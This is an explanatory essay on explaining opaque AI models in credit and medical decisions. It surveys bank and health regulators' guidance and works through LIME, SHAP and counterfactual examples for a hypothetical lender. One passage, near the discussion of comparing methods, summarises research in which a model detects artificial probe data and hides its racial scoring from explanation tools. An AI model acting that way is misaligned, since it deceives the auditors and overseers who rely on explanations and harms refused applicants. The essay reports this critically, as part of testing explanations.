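But their question was very different from the lender's choice. People moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but not explainable at all and one that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate". Hardly anyone would want a model that is always wrong, however clear its explanations. Preferring accuracy on that scale is therefore weak evidence that someone would give up a true reason to raise the AUC from 0.72 to 0.74. The researchers also defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which they admit may have made it sound more valuable.

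ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a newer experiment by researchers in Dublin. In it, 859 British adults imagined losing a court case that a judge had decided with help from AI. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 if participants learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 if they learned how it had reached its recommendation. Feeling respected accounted for most of the link between explanations and trust.

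Participants in the experiment did not have to give up accuracy for an explanation, so the results can't show which people would choose. They do support the argument from respect, since people seem to value an explanation even when they lose. But the fall in appeals is good only if the ruling was right. If the AI had made a mistake, a reassuring explanation could stop someone from challenging it. The press release doesn't report any test of whether people could tell a true explanation from a false one.

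The jurors' preferences also don't settle what is justified. Their votes show what 36 people wanted after hearing the arguments, and that is a good reason to doubt a rule that treats stroke scans and job applications alike, as Van der Veer and colleagues conclude. But even if most people would accept opaque lending, that wouldn't entitle the lender to mislead the 150 people it harms. The votes also can't establish that the more accurate model has to be opaque, because the organisers built that assumption into the question.

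Surveys would be more useful for estimating the harms in the lender's calculation. The lender could ask people it has refused what they did after reading their letters and how much time or money they lost because of a wrong reason. Their answers could replace the guesses of 0.5 and 4 in the table.

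## What bank and health regulators accept in place of a full explanation

Bank supervisors mainly want to know whether a bank could lose money because a model is wrong. Medical device regulators want to know whether a device is safe and works. Both can find this out without knowing why a bank refused a particular applicant or why software flagged a particular scan. They have therefore had to decide what evidence to accept when nobody can fully explain a model.

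### How banks check the models they rely on

Banks check their models under guidance on model risk management. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed such guidance from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Only a couple of the texts mentioned explainability by name, but nearly all assumed that someone at the bank understands the model.

This assumption matters for documentation, because developers have to write down the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limits. The hypothetical lender can record which data it used, how it grew the 100 trees in its ensemble and what AUC they reached, but not how a missed payment leads to a refusal, because that differs between paths through the trees.

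People who did not build the model then check its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense for its purpose. A validator can read the lender's scorecard line by line and ask why a short time in the job lowers the score by 10 points. If it deducted points for having savings, she would notice without looking at any data. She has no such scorecard for the ensemble, so she could miss an equally absurd pattern if it happened to fit the training cases.

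Monitoring depends less on understanding the model. The lender expects 392 defaults among the 7,000 people the ensemble approves, or 5.6%, and if nothing has changed, the actual rate will usually fall between about 5.1% and 6.1%. If 455 borrowers default (6.5%), something has probably changed, and the lender can see this without examining the ensemble's trees. Finding out what has changed is harder. The warning also comes late, because the lender may wait up to two years to learn who defaulted.

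Finally, someone independent must be able to criticise the model and get it changed. Some guidance also calls for the business staff who use a model to question its assumptions when the results look odd, which is difficult unless someone can tell them what those assumptions are.

Banks may spend less effort on low-risk models than on high-risk ones. A model is rated riskier if it is more complex or affects customers more. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note the irony that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it.

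Supervisors disagree about how well a bank must understand a model built by another company. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had built it. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the bank using it does not fully understand it. Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to validate such a model on the best information available.

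### A proposal to waive explainability for better models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues work at the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises financial supervisors. Their September 2025 paper represents only their own views, so a bank can't cite it as a rule, but it is unusually direct about what to give up when explainability and accuracy conflict.

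Supervisors start from a fairly strict position. For critical decisions, they could require either an inherently explainable model or a set of sufficiently informative explanation techniques. They have little confidence in any single technique because the explanations can misstate what the model did, change drastically after a small change in the data, fail to hold for other groups of people, and sound plausible when they are wrong.

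They then ask supervisors to acknowledge that explainability may reduce performance. As a first step, developers would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs in a range of quite different scenarios. A bolder step is a waiver that would let a bank use a model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models, the shortfall is limited, and the bank adds enough safeguards for the risk involved.

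Most of these safeguards substitute for a full explanation. The bank, and perhaps an outside party, would frequently test whether the model's results are stable and repeatable. The bank would also monitor the output, tighten its control of the data and strengthen human oversight. It could install a circuit breaker, which automatically stops the model in extreme conditions. The lender might set its ensemble to shut down if the share of applicants it rates as high-risk doubled within a week, and go back to the scorecard until someone had found the cause. For models that could seriously harm customers or the bank itself, supervisors could require the bank to be ready to stop using them quickly.

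It is unclear whether the lender's ensemble would qualify. Its AUC lead of 0.02 is statistically clear, with a 95% interval of 0.012 to 0.028. Cutting bad loans from 420 to 392 is less clearly a "significant" improvement, and the paper gives no threshold. It also doesn't explain how to establish that a shortfall in explainability is limited. That will be awkward in practice because, as the paper also reports, there is no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete.

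A supervisor could waive only its own standard, so an American lender with such a waiver would still have to give rejected applicants specific reasons under Regulation B.

### Limiting what an opaque model can do to a bank's capital

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that banks use to calculate regulatory capital, the minimum amount of shareholders' money a bank must have to absorb losses. Some banks are allowed to estimate the riskiness of their loans with their own models. A lower estimate lets the bank hold less capital, so the bank gains from underestimating the risk, at least until the losses arrive.

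An output floor limits this gain. Under the international rules known as Basel III, a bank first calculates its risk-weighted assets, meaning its assets adjusted for risk, with its own models. It then repeats the calculation with the regulator's standard weights and uses

risk-weighted assets = max(own models' figure, 72.5% × standard figure).

Suppose a bank's only assets are €1 billion of consumer loans, which the standard rules weight at 75%. Its risk-weighted assets are then €750 million, and at a minimum ratio of 8% it needs €60 million of capital. Under the bank's own model, risk-weighted assets are only €450 million, which would require €36 million. The floor is 72.5% of €750 million, or about €544 million, so the bank needs €43.5 million, less than under the standard rules but more than under its own model.

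For complex AI models, the authors suggest either permitting them only for certain kinds of risk and exposure or setting a stricter floor. With a floor of 85%, for example, the same bank would need €51 million. The floor protects depositors from unnoticed errors, whether or not anyone understands the model. The drawback is that it applies equally whether the model is right or wrong about the loans. The authors still prefer it to a ban, which would remove much of a bank's incentive to develop better risk models.

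### One sentence on interpretability in the new American guidance

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on which American banks had built their model risk management. The new, shorter text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2.

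The agencies mention interpretability once, in the passage on conceptual soundness. They accept that validators may need to examine the theory behind some models, but for others they suggest more practical checks, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". They don't define interpretability or require it.

Because of the "or", the lender's validator could benchmark the ensemble against the scorecard, find that it ranks applicants better, and record this as evidence of conceptual soundness. She would not have to show that anyone can understand the ensemble. Benchmarking is useful evidence, but it would have favoured the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective, because that model predicted deaths well.

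The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow SR 26-2, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor control of models. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, and tell banks to choose controls for them through their own risk management. The guidance covers other AI models, so it would apply to the lender's ensemble but not to its customer chatbot.

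OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, also rescinded a 2021 handbook for bank examiners. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the handbook called for deciding whether a model was explainable enough for its particular use, and told examiners to check whether the bank's risk ratings took explainability into account. Neither of the American texts in their 2025 review is therefore still in effect, and anyone who quotes the paper on US practice should say so. The OCC announced in April that the agencies would ask for comments on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents, so more guidance may follow.

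### Canada and Singapore name explainability

By contrast, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, added guidance on explainability for each stage of a model's life. Respondents to its consultation on a draft had asked for more. The final text, *Guideline E-23*, takes effect on 1 May 2027.

Under E-23, the lender would have to think about explainability before building a model. When setting out why it wants the model, it should consider how much explainability the use requires and whether a "black box" needs alternative controls. The developers then set explainability requirements, which may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, the law and its potential effect on customers. An independent reviewer evaluates whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. Before launch, the lender reviews the requirements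 again and gives explanations to the "appropriate stakeholders".

This is a much better procedure than a single sentence about interpretability measures, because the lender has to decide what it needs before it comes to favor the ensemble for its AUC. But the approval stage is lenient, since OSFI lets an institution approve a model with known weaknesses if there are compensating controls or if the model's stakeholders justify using it anyway. The lender could presumably cite the 28 fewer bad loans as justification, and OSFI doesn't state how large a gain would be enough.

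OSFI also defines "stakeholders" narrowly, as the people and units involved in a model's life, use and governance, such as developers, reviewers and the legal team. This excludes a refused applicant, so the lender could explain the ensemble to every stakeholder without telling the applicant anything.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and, as Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence risk management* records, to all forms of AI, including the generative AI and agents that US regulators left out. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms may tailor their approach to their own risks.

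The central bank's announcement of the draft, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), listed transparency and explainability among the controls that firms should apply over an AI system's life, in proportion to its risk. The expectations on oversight take effect in October 2027 and those on life-cycle controls in October 2028. If the final version still treats explainability as a life-cycle control, banks in Singapore have nearly two years before their supervisor expects them to have explainability controls in place.

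### What health authorities ask for

In *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021), the World Health Organization (WHO) treats explainability as an ethical principle and asks for AI that developers, clinicians, patients and regulators can understand, with explanations suited to the people receiving them. The WHO accepts that making AI fully explainable may make it less accurate, and vice versa, and does not say which should take priority. It is firmer on testing, calling for developers to test every algorithm rigorously in the settings where clinicians will use it.

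Device regulators put more weight on performance. In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of guiding principles. The regulators want users to be told what a device is for, how its developer built and tested it, how well it performs and where it may fail. They also want users to be told the device's logic, meaning how it reached a result, but only when that information is available.

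This list could be sensible for the radiologist with the stroke patient. She may not learn which features of the scan led the software to flag a stroke, but she should learn that it misses, say, 8% of small strokes, or that its developer never tested it on scans from older machines. Either fact could lead her to look again at a scan the software had marked as clear, while a picture of the "important" pixels might not.

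WHO's guidance and the joint principles are voluntary, but under device law a developer generally can't sell a higher-risk device without giving a regulator satisfactory evidence that it is safe and works. American law allows an explanation to replace some of this scrutiny. Since 2016 it has excluded certain decision-support software from regulation as a device, partly on condition that a clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A tool that shows the reasons for its recommendations may therefore avoid the FDA review that an opaque one needs. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exclusion, however clear its explanations are, so the stroke software would still need FDA review.

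### Whether trials protect patients better than explanations

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that regulators should go further and stop asking for after-the-fact explanations in medicine. They object that such explanations come from a simpler stand-in model and may have nothing to do with how the opaque model produced its output. Doctors then believe they understand the system when they don't, and nobody can use an explanation that may be untrue to hold the developer to account. They want regulators to focus on safety and effectiveness, and to put more medical AI through clinical trials.

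Their objection is to post-hoc explanations, and doesn't apply to an interpretable model, whose reasons are its own.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) illustrates the problem with a common technique, which colours the parts of a chest X-ray that most affected a diagnosis of pneumonia. If the brightest area covers part of the lung and the edge of the heart, the software may have used the cloudy patch that a radiologist would look for, the outline of the heart, or a texture in the image that means nothing to a human. The map looks the same in all three cases, and a doctor will tend to assume that the software used the feature she would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, including on patients from other hospitals.

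The Swedish MASAI trial measured the benefits of breast-screening software without explaining how the software reached its scores. The software scored women's mammograms for risk, and one radiologist read the lower-risk scans while two read the riskiest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues published the first results, for about 80,000 women, in 2023. Screening with the software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. A woman deciding whether to accept this kind of screening learns more from those figures than from a coloured map showing which parts of her scan affected her score.

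However, most medical AI has not been through such a trial. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 130 FDA-authorised AI devices and found that developers had tested 126 of them only on past data. If a regulator accepted trials in place of explanations but didn't require the trials, patients would have the protection of neither.

Validation can also come too late. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using a tool from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it independently at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC was 0.63, against the 0.76 to 0.83 the company had reported, and it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The episode partly supports both sides. An outside test exposed the failure and no explanation did, but hospitals had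 used the tool for years without such a test.

Explanations can also reveal why a model fails. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied systems that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays but did badly on images from new hospitals. Using explanation techniques, they found evidence that the systems relied partly on text markers and other features at the edges of the images, which differed between hospitals. A developer who knows this can fix the training data instead of guessing why the AUC dropped.

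Ghassemi and colleagues think explanation methods can help developers and auditors find faults in a model, but they object to doctors relying on them for an individual patient. That seems right for the coloured maps, because a developer can compare thousands of them and test any pattern she finds, while a radiologist has only a few minutes to look at one.

### Why a refused customer may still have no reasons

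The table shows what each text accepts when a full explanation is missing.

| Text | What it asks about explanation | What it accepts instead | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, 2025 | An explainable model or informative techniques for critical uses | Clearly better performance, with stability tests, monitoring, human oversight and circuit breakers | Authors' proposal |
| SR 26-2, United States | Interpretability measures, as one option | Benchmarking against other models | Unenforceable guidance |
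| E-23, Canada | A level suited to the use, reviewed independently | Compensating controls or a justification | From May 2027 |
| Singapore's guidelines | Explainability controls in proportion to risk, in the draft | Depends on the firm's risks | October 2027; life-cycle controls October 2028 |
| WHO, 2021 | Explanations suited to the audience | No fixed substitute; rigorous testing expected in any case | Voluntary |
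| US, Canadian and British device regulators, 2024 | The device's logic, when available | Information on performance, limits and known failures | Voluntary |

Bank supervisors mainly accept evidence that the bank can detect and survive a bad model, and medical device regulators accept evidence that patients do well. Patients can learn much of what they want to know from the device evidence, but the bank evidence is hardly relevant to an applicant who was refused credit.

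This follows from what the bank rules are for. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and OSFI defines it as the risk of adverse financial impact, including damage to the institution's reputation. If a lender refuses a woman who would have repaid, it loses a little interest. Under these definitions, her loss counts only if she sues or if enough people complain to damage the lender's reputation.

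Validation also measures average performance. Suppose 50 of the lender's 10,000 applicants have a missed payment recorded by mistake. The ensemble's AUC would barely change, and a validator could truthfully report that the model is sound. Each of the 50 would have good reason to challenge a refusal, but to do so she would need to know that the missed payment had counted against her.

Monitoring is even less likely to help her, because it covers only borrowers the lender approved. If the ensemble began rejecting more applicants who would have repaid, the default rate among approved borrowers might not rise. A hospital, by contrast, can follow up with patients whose scans the software marked as clear.

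Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that guidance on model risk does not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to the customers its models affect, and think it should include simple explanations and channels for complaints and redress. Singapore's central bank already has separate principles under which customers should be able to ask about an AI-driven decision, appeal against it and have it reviewed. Until supervisors elsewhere combine model-risk guidance with customer protections, a lender has to prepare its validation file and its refusal letters separately, and passing its supervisor's review is no evidence that the letters are true.

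## Producing an explanation of an opaque model and checking that it is true

A lender that keeps its ensemble needs a separate method to find the reasons for each refusal, usually LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual search. These methods alter an applicant's data, rerun the ensemble and record how its estimate changes, without reading its trees. Because each method alters the data differently, they can give different reasons for the same refusal.

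Suppose the ensemble uses only two factors, debt and job history. An applicant owes €18,000, which is 45% of her €40,000 income, and has been in her job for 8 months. The average applicant owes 29% of income and has been in the job for 24 months. The ensemble estimates her risk of default at 0.30, compared with an average of 0.10. The lender refuses anyone above 0.12.

### LIME fits a simple model around one applicant

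LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the ensemble, but only for people similar to the applicant.

1. The software invents perhaps 1,000 applicants by making random changes to her data.
2. The ensemble estimates the risk of each invented applicant.
3. The software gives more weight to those who most resemble her.
4. It fits a straight-line formula g to the results, choosing the coefficients that minimise the sum of weight × (ensemble's estimate − g's estimate)².

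Suppose the fitted formula adds 0.01 to the risk for each percentage point of debt and 0.0075 for each month less in the job. The lender needs to turn these slopes into contributions. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, do this by multiplying each slope by the applicant's distance from the average. She is 16 points above average on debt and 16 months below it on job history, so debt contributes 0.16 and job history 0.12.

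These contributions add up to 0.28, although her risk is only 0.20 above average. In this ensemble, high debt and a short job history each increase the other's effect on risk, and LIME has counted that joint effect twice, once in each slope. The method doesn't require the contributions to add up to the difference between her risk and the average. They also depend on how widely the software samples around her and, to some extent, on which points it happens to draw.

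### SHAP divides the risk between the factors

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) avoids the double counting by using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the factors, and the winnings are the 0.20 by which her risk exceeds the average.

SHAP needs the ensemble's estimate for every combination of known and unknown factors. An ensemble can't normally run with a missing value, so the software fills in the unknown factor with other applicants' values and averages the results. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.10 with neither factor known, 0.18 with debt alone, 0.14 with job history alone and 0.30 with both. How much debt adds depends on whether job history is already known, so SHAP averages over both orders in which the two factors can be added.

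| Order | Debt adds | Job history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08 | 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12 |
| Job history first | 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16 | 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Debt therefore contributes 0.12 and job history 0.08, which add up to exactly 0.20. For n factors, the contribution of factor j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other factors, |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the average estimate when only those factors are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before j. With two factors it is always 1/2. With 20 factors there are more than a million sets, so the software usually samples them, although a version for tree ensembles can calculate the exact figures quickly.

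SHAP's fair-looking split, 0.12 for debt and 0.08 for job history, does not show how much the combination mattered. Debt alone adds 0.08 and job history alone adds 0.04. The other 0.08 arises only because she has both problems, and SHAP assigns half of it to each.

The lender also has to choose whose data fill the gaps. SHAP compares her with the average applicant if the lender uses data from all applicants, or with people who only just got a loan if it uses theirs. As with the scorecard's points, the two comparisons can put the factors in a different order, and Regulation B allows both. Filling gaps at random can also create implausible people, such as someone with a tiny income and another applicant's enormous debts, and the ensemble may give strange results for cases unlike any in its training data.

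### Searching for a change that reverses the refusal

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would have led the ensemble to approve the application. The software tries many altered applications until one is approved, then looks for smaller changes that also lead to approval. Most programs take shortcuts, so the change they find is small but may not be the smallest.

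Suppose the search finds that cutting her debts by €7,200, to €10,800, would bring her risk down to 0.12. Two more years in the job, for a total of 32 months, would do the same with her debts unchanged. Which change is smaller depends on how the lender weighs debt against time in the job, and there is no natural way to convert one into the other. The search should also leave out changes that nobody can make. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of a borrower who would have got credit if he were younger. He can't change his age, but he may be able to cancel a credit card.

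The lender can't derive a counterfactual from the SHAP figures. Debt contributes 0.12 to her risk, but repaying some of it wouldn't necessarily lower her risk by 0.12. The fall depends on how much she repays, and the lender can find it only by running the ensemble on the new amount.

### What to put in the refusal letter

The lender could turn these results into the following letter:

> We refused your application because our automated model estimated too high a risk that you would not repay. The main reason was your debts of €18,000 on an income of €40,000. The second was that you have been in your job for only 8 months, which made the debts count for more. If your debts had been €10,800 or less and nothing else had changed, we would have approved the loan. If any of these figures is wrong, please tell us and we will assess your application again. You can also ask for a member of staff to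 review the decision.

A bare statement of principal reasons, such as "amount of debt; length of employment", would be much shorter. It would be true, and American law requires little more, but it wouldn't tell the applicant how much debt was too much or that the two problems made each other worse.

A counterfactual alone has nearly the opposite fault, because it gives her a target for her debts but doesn't mention job history, which accounts for 40% of her extra risk. If the lender had typed 8 months instead of 80, she would have no reason to look for the mistake. The counterfactual also describes only one way to qualify. After another year in the job, she would qualify with debts of about €12,200, so if she aimed for €10,800 she would repay about €1,400 more than she had to. The EU's highest court has suggested counterfactuals in cases like this, but a lender that sends only a counterfactual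 leaves out information it already has.

Both versions also leave out why debt should count against anyone, which Górski thinks is the most serious gap. He calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a company can comply on paper with figures that mean nothing to the recipient. He compares lenders to a judge, whom people expect to set out the facts, the rules and an argument connecting them, rather than report which neurons fired when she decided the case. He wants the same kind of explanation from lenders, including which kinds of data they used, why those data are relevant and how they used the score in the decision.

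Some evidence suggests that the technical output is hard to use. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts examined the output of current explanation methods and found it difficult to understand and poorly suited to helping people exercise their rights. They were divided on whether it met the GDPR's requirements. Górski also cites earlier work in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret LIME and SHAP results.

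His remedy has its own risk, however, because a lender could justify almost any refusal with a sensible argument about debt, even if the ensemble had relied mainly on something else. A judge's ruling can be appealed if her reasons don't support it, but a refused applicant can't see whether the lender's argument matches how the ensemble decided. The lender should therefore use SHAP or another method to find out which factors mattered, and only then explain why they are good grounds for refusing a loan. If it can't defend one of those factors, it should reconsider the model.

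### Checking that the reasons are true

The simplest test of faithfulness is to change the factor that the letter gives as the main reason and run the ensemble again. For each of the 3,000 people it refuses, the lender replaces that factor and then every other factor, one at a time, with the average applicant's value and records how far the predicted risk falls. In the example, replacing debt lowers the risk by 0.16 and replacing job history lowers it by 0.12, which supports the letter. If another factor produces a bigger fall than the one in the letter for 150 of the 3,000 people, about 5% of the letters probably give the wrong main reason. Changing factors separately can miss their joint effects, but the test takes little enough computation to run for every refused applicant.

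A lender can also test its explanation method on a model whose reasons it already knows, its scorecard. If SHAP attributes a refusal to job history when the points table attributes it to a missed payment, either the method or the lender's software is wrong. Selbæk and Hammer found a bug of this kind in their own work. For models that predict a number, the standard LIME software stores its coefficients under one label and a copy with the signs reversed under another. Reading the more obvious label reversed every explanation. They now check for this error by running LIME on a model whose output they know rises with one factor.

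*The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay on AI assurance, reports a 2025 proof by Shrisha Rao that an explanation simpler than the model must disagree with it on some possible input. Rao also concludes that no regulation can guarantee unrestricted models, simple explanations and low explanation error at once. The essay points out that the disagreements may occur only on inputs that never come up. For example, a summary of the ensemble does no harm if it is wrong only for applicants with 300 years in the job. The lender should measure the disagreement on its actual applicants, and measure it again when it starts lending to a new group, such as students. The proof is also less of a problem for a counterfactual about one applicant, because the counterfactual doesn't try to describe the whole model and the lender can confirm it by running the model.

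The lender can separately test whether explanations are stable by running LIME 20 times on the same application with different random draws, or by changing the applicant's income by €50, and counting how often the main reason changes. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* treats instability as inherent in replacing a complex function with a simple one, and considers an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases worse than none. This seems too sweeping. The exact version of SHAP for trees uses no random draws, so it always gives the same figures for the same application and comparison group. An abrupt change in the main reason is also sometimes correct, because the ensemble's own estimate changes abruptly. The worrying cases are those where the main reason changes but the estimate hardly does.

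The lender can also compare methods. In the example, LIME and SHAP both rank debt first but differ on the amounts. They can also differ on the order. Suppose the ensemble treats all debts above 40% of income alike, and an applicant owes 60%. If LIME samples only close to her, small changes in debt will make no difference to the prediction, and LIME will give debt a contribution near zero. SHAP compares her with the average applicant, who owes far less, and may rank debt as the main factor. Neither result is wrong, because LIME measures the effect of a small change and SHAP measures the difference from a typical applicant. A refusal letter normally needs the second. Selbæk and Hammer cite research showing that methods routinely differ on which factors drove a prediction. A lender should therefore choose its method in advance, because if it picked case by case it could nearly always find one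 that gives a comfortable answer.

Agreement between LIME and SHAP doesn't prove much either, because both rely on artificial applicants and can fail together. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* by building a model that scored real people by race alone but switched to a harmless factor when it detected artificial data. LIME, and to a lesser extent SHAP, then ranked the harmless factor as the main reason. An ordinary lender is unlikely to do this on purpose, but a bank that rents a scoring model can't rule it out from the explanations alone.

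Finally, the lender should check that the change it suggests would alter the outcome. It can enter a debt of €10,800 in the application and confirm that the ensemble approves it. But if the applicant repays €7,200 from her savings, a fuller model that counts savings might still refuse her, so the lender should test that case too. It should also run old counterfactuals through any new model before launching it, since an applicant may spend a year paying off debt to meet a target that no longer applies. To be fair to her, the lender could honour the old target for a fixed period.

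Some letters will fail one of these tests. The lender can hold those back and have a loan officer review the files, which is much better than sending a reason it has grounds to doubt.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

In a September 2026 study, Selbæk and Hammer propose a more general test. If an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its inputs, someone should be able to predict the model's output from the explanation alone. For SHAP, they sort past cases by one factor, such as debt, divide them into 20 groups and average debt's contribution in each group, which gives a curve for that factor. To predict the model's output for a new case, they read off the value from each factor's curve and add the values up. They don't tune anything to improve the fit, so a good result can't come from a learning algorithm filling in what the explanation missed.

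The test covered 13 real datasets and four kinds of opaque model. R² measures how well the rebuilt predictor matches the opaque model, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. AUC measures how well each predictor ranks the real outcomes, and applies only to the eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Partial dependence, an older method, plots the model's average prediction as one factor varies. Accumulated local effects is a variant meant for factors that rise and fall together.

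| Predictor | Match with the opaque model (R²) | AUC on real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | – | 0.917 |
| Spline model, fitted directly to the data | – | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.798 | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.890 |
| Linear model, fitted directly to the data | – | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.540 | 0.845 |

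SHAP came first and LIME last. LIME did poorly partly because its fitting procedure shrinks the coefficients, so it understated the effects. When the researchers rescaled the curves, LIME's R² rose to 0.762 and SHAP's to 0.823. SHAP's lead over partial dependence depended on the data. On artificial data with unrelated factors, partial dependence was very slightly better, as the researchers' theory predicts. Debt and income are usually related, so a lender has more reason to prefer SHAP.

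The study also tested the measures used to grade explanations. The researchers damaged explanations by adding noise or by shuffling each curve, so that low debt might get the effect of high debt. Then they counted how often each measure gave the intact explanation a better score than the damaged one, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Measure | Preferred the intact explanation, average | Preferred it to the shuffled one |
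|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's test | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 73.8% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 32.4% | 28.3% |

Sparseness and complexity measure whether an explanation concentrates on a few factors. Noise tends to exaggerate one factor at random, which makes a worthless explanation look focused. A vendor that advertises "clear, focused explanations" may therefore be reporting a score that rises when the explanations get worse. Infidelity handled noise well but usually gave the shuffled version the better score. The researchers admit that their way of damaging explanations may favor their own test, so that test's high score is less informative than the other tests' failures.

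These failures are less surprising given how seldom researchers define what they are trying to achieve. *Position* (2026) used a language model to survey 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should accomplish.

### Whether this justifies keeping the opaque model

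Selbæk and Hammer think their results are some evidence against Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model for high-stakes decisions. The opaque model's AUC was 0.017 higher than that of the spline model, an interpretable model that adds up one curve per factor. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP came within 0.005 of the spline model. They argue that an organisation can therefore keep the more accurate model, and that its explanations will convey nearly as much as the interpretable model would have. They accept that a faithfulness score can't settle questions of audit, recourse or contestability.

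Their own analysis reveals a weakness in the argument. The opaque model's remaining advantage comes from interactions, such as high debt being worse with a short job history, and curves that show one factor at a time can't convey interactions. The explanation is therefore least informative about the part of the model that makes it worth keeping. The lender needs the ensemble only for applicants on whom it disagrees with the spline model, and those applicants need to know about the interaction. A letter does include the applicant's share of any joint effect, because it uses her own SHAP figures rather than averages over many people, but this difference also means that the study hasn't tested the letters.

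An AUC of 0.895 also doesn't show that the explanations are correct. An R² of 0.798 leaves about a fifth of the variation in the opaque model's scores unexplained, whereas the spline model's curves fully determine its scores. The study contains no loan data, because the researchers dropped a credit dataset in which most columns had only two values. A lender with a similar gap between its own models could cite the study as a reason to test its explanations properly before giving up the ensemble. The lender would still have to show that an interpretable model with a few interactions couldn't close the gap.

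### What a true explanation can't tell an applicant

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may describe a bad decision. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) states in its definition of faithfulness that if a model discriminates against a group, an explanation that correctly shows this is faithful.

It is harder for the applicant to use the explanation to show that the lender was wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the common methods can't establish this, even when her intuitions about lending are correct. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the lender would have approved her with €50 less debt. Two applicants this similar should presumably get the same decision, so one decision looks wrong, but it could be the approval. Sometimes neither is wrong, as when a lender refuses someone aged 17 and accepts someone aged 18.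 A surprising LIME result is even weaker evidence, because the flaw it reveals may not have changed any decision.

Their proof concerns what an explanation shows by itself. The woman with the false record can still learn what to dispute from a letter that names the missed payment, and she can then use her bank statement to prove the lender wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues also count disagreement between equally good models as grounds for a challenge. A lender could measure this disagreement by training 100 versions of its ensemble that perform equally well and differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed. Suppose 62 would refuse the applicant and 38 would approve her. Whichever decision her data warrant, at least 38 of the versions are wrong, so a lender that picked one at random had at least a 38% chance of misjudging her. If all 100 refuse her, that chance could be zero or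 higher, because the versions might share a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to this figure. Training 100 versions costs money, but the lender needs to do it only once for each new model. It could then run every applicant through all of them and send cases where the versions disagree to a loan officer, without waiting for a complaint.

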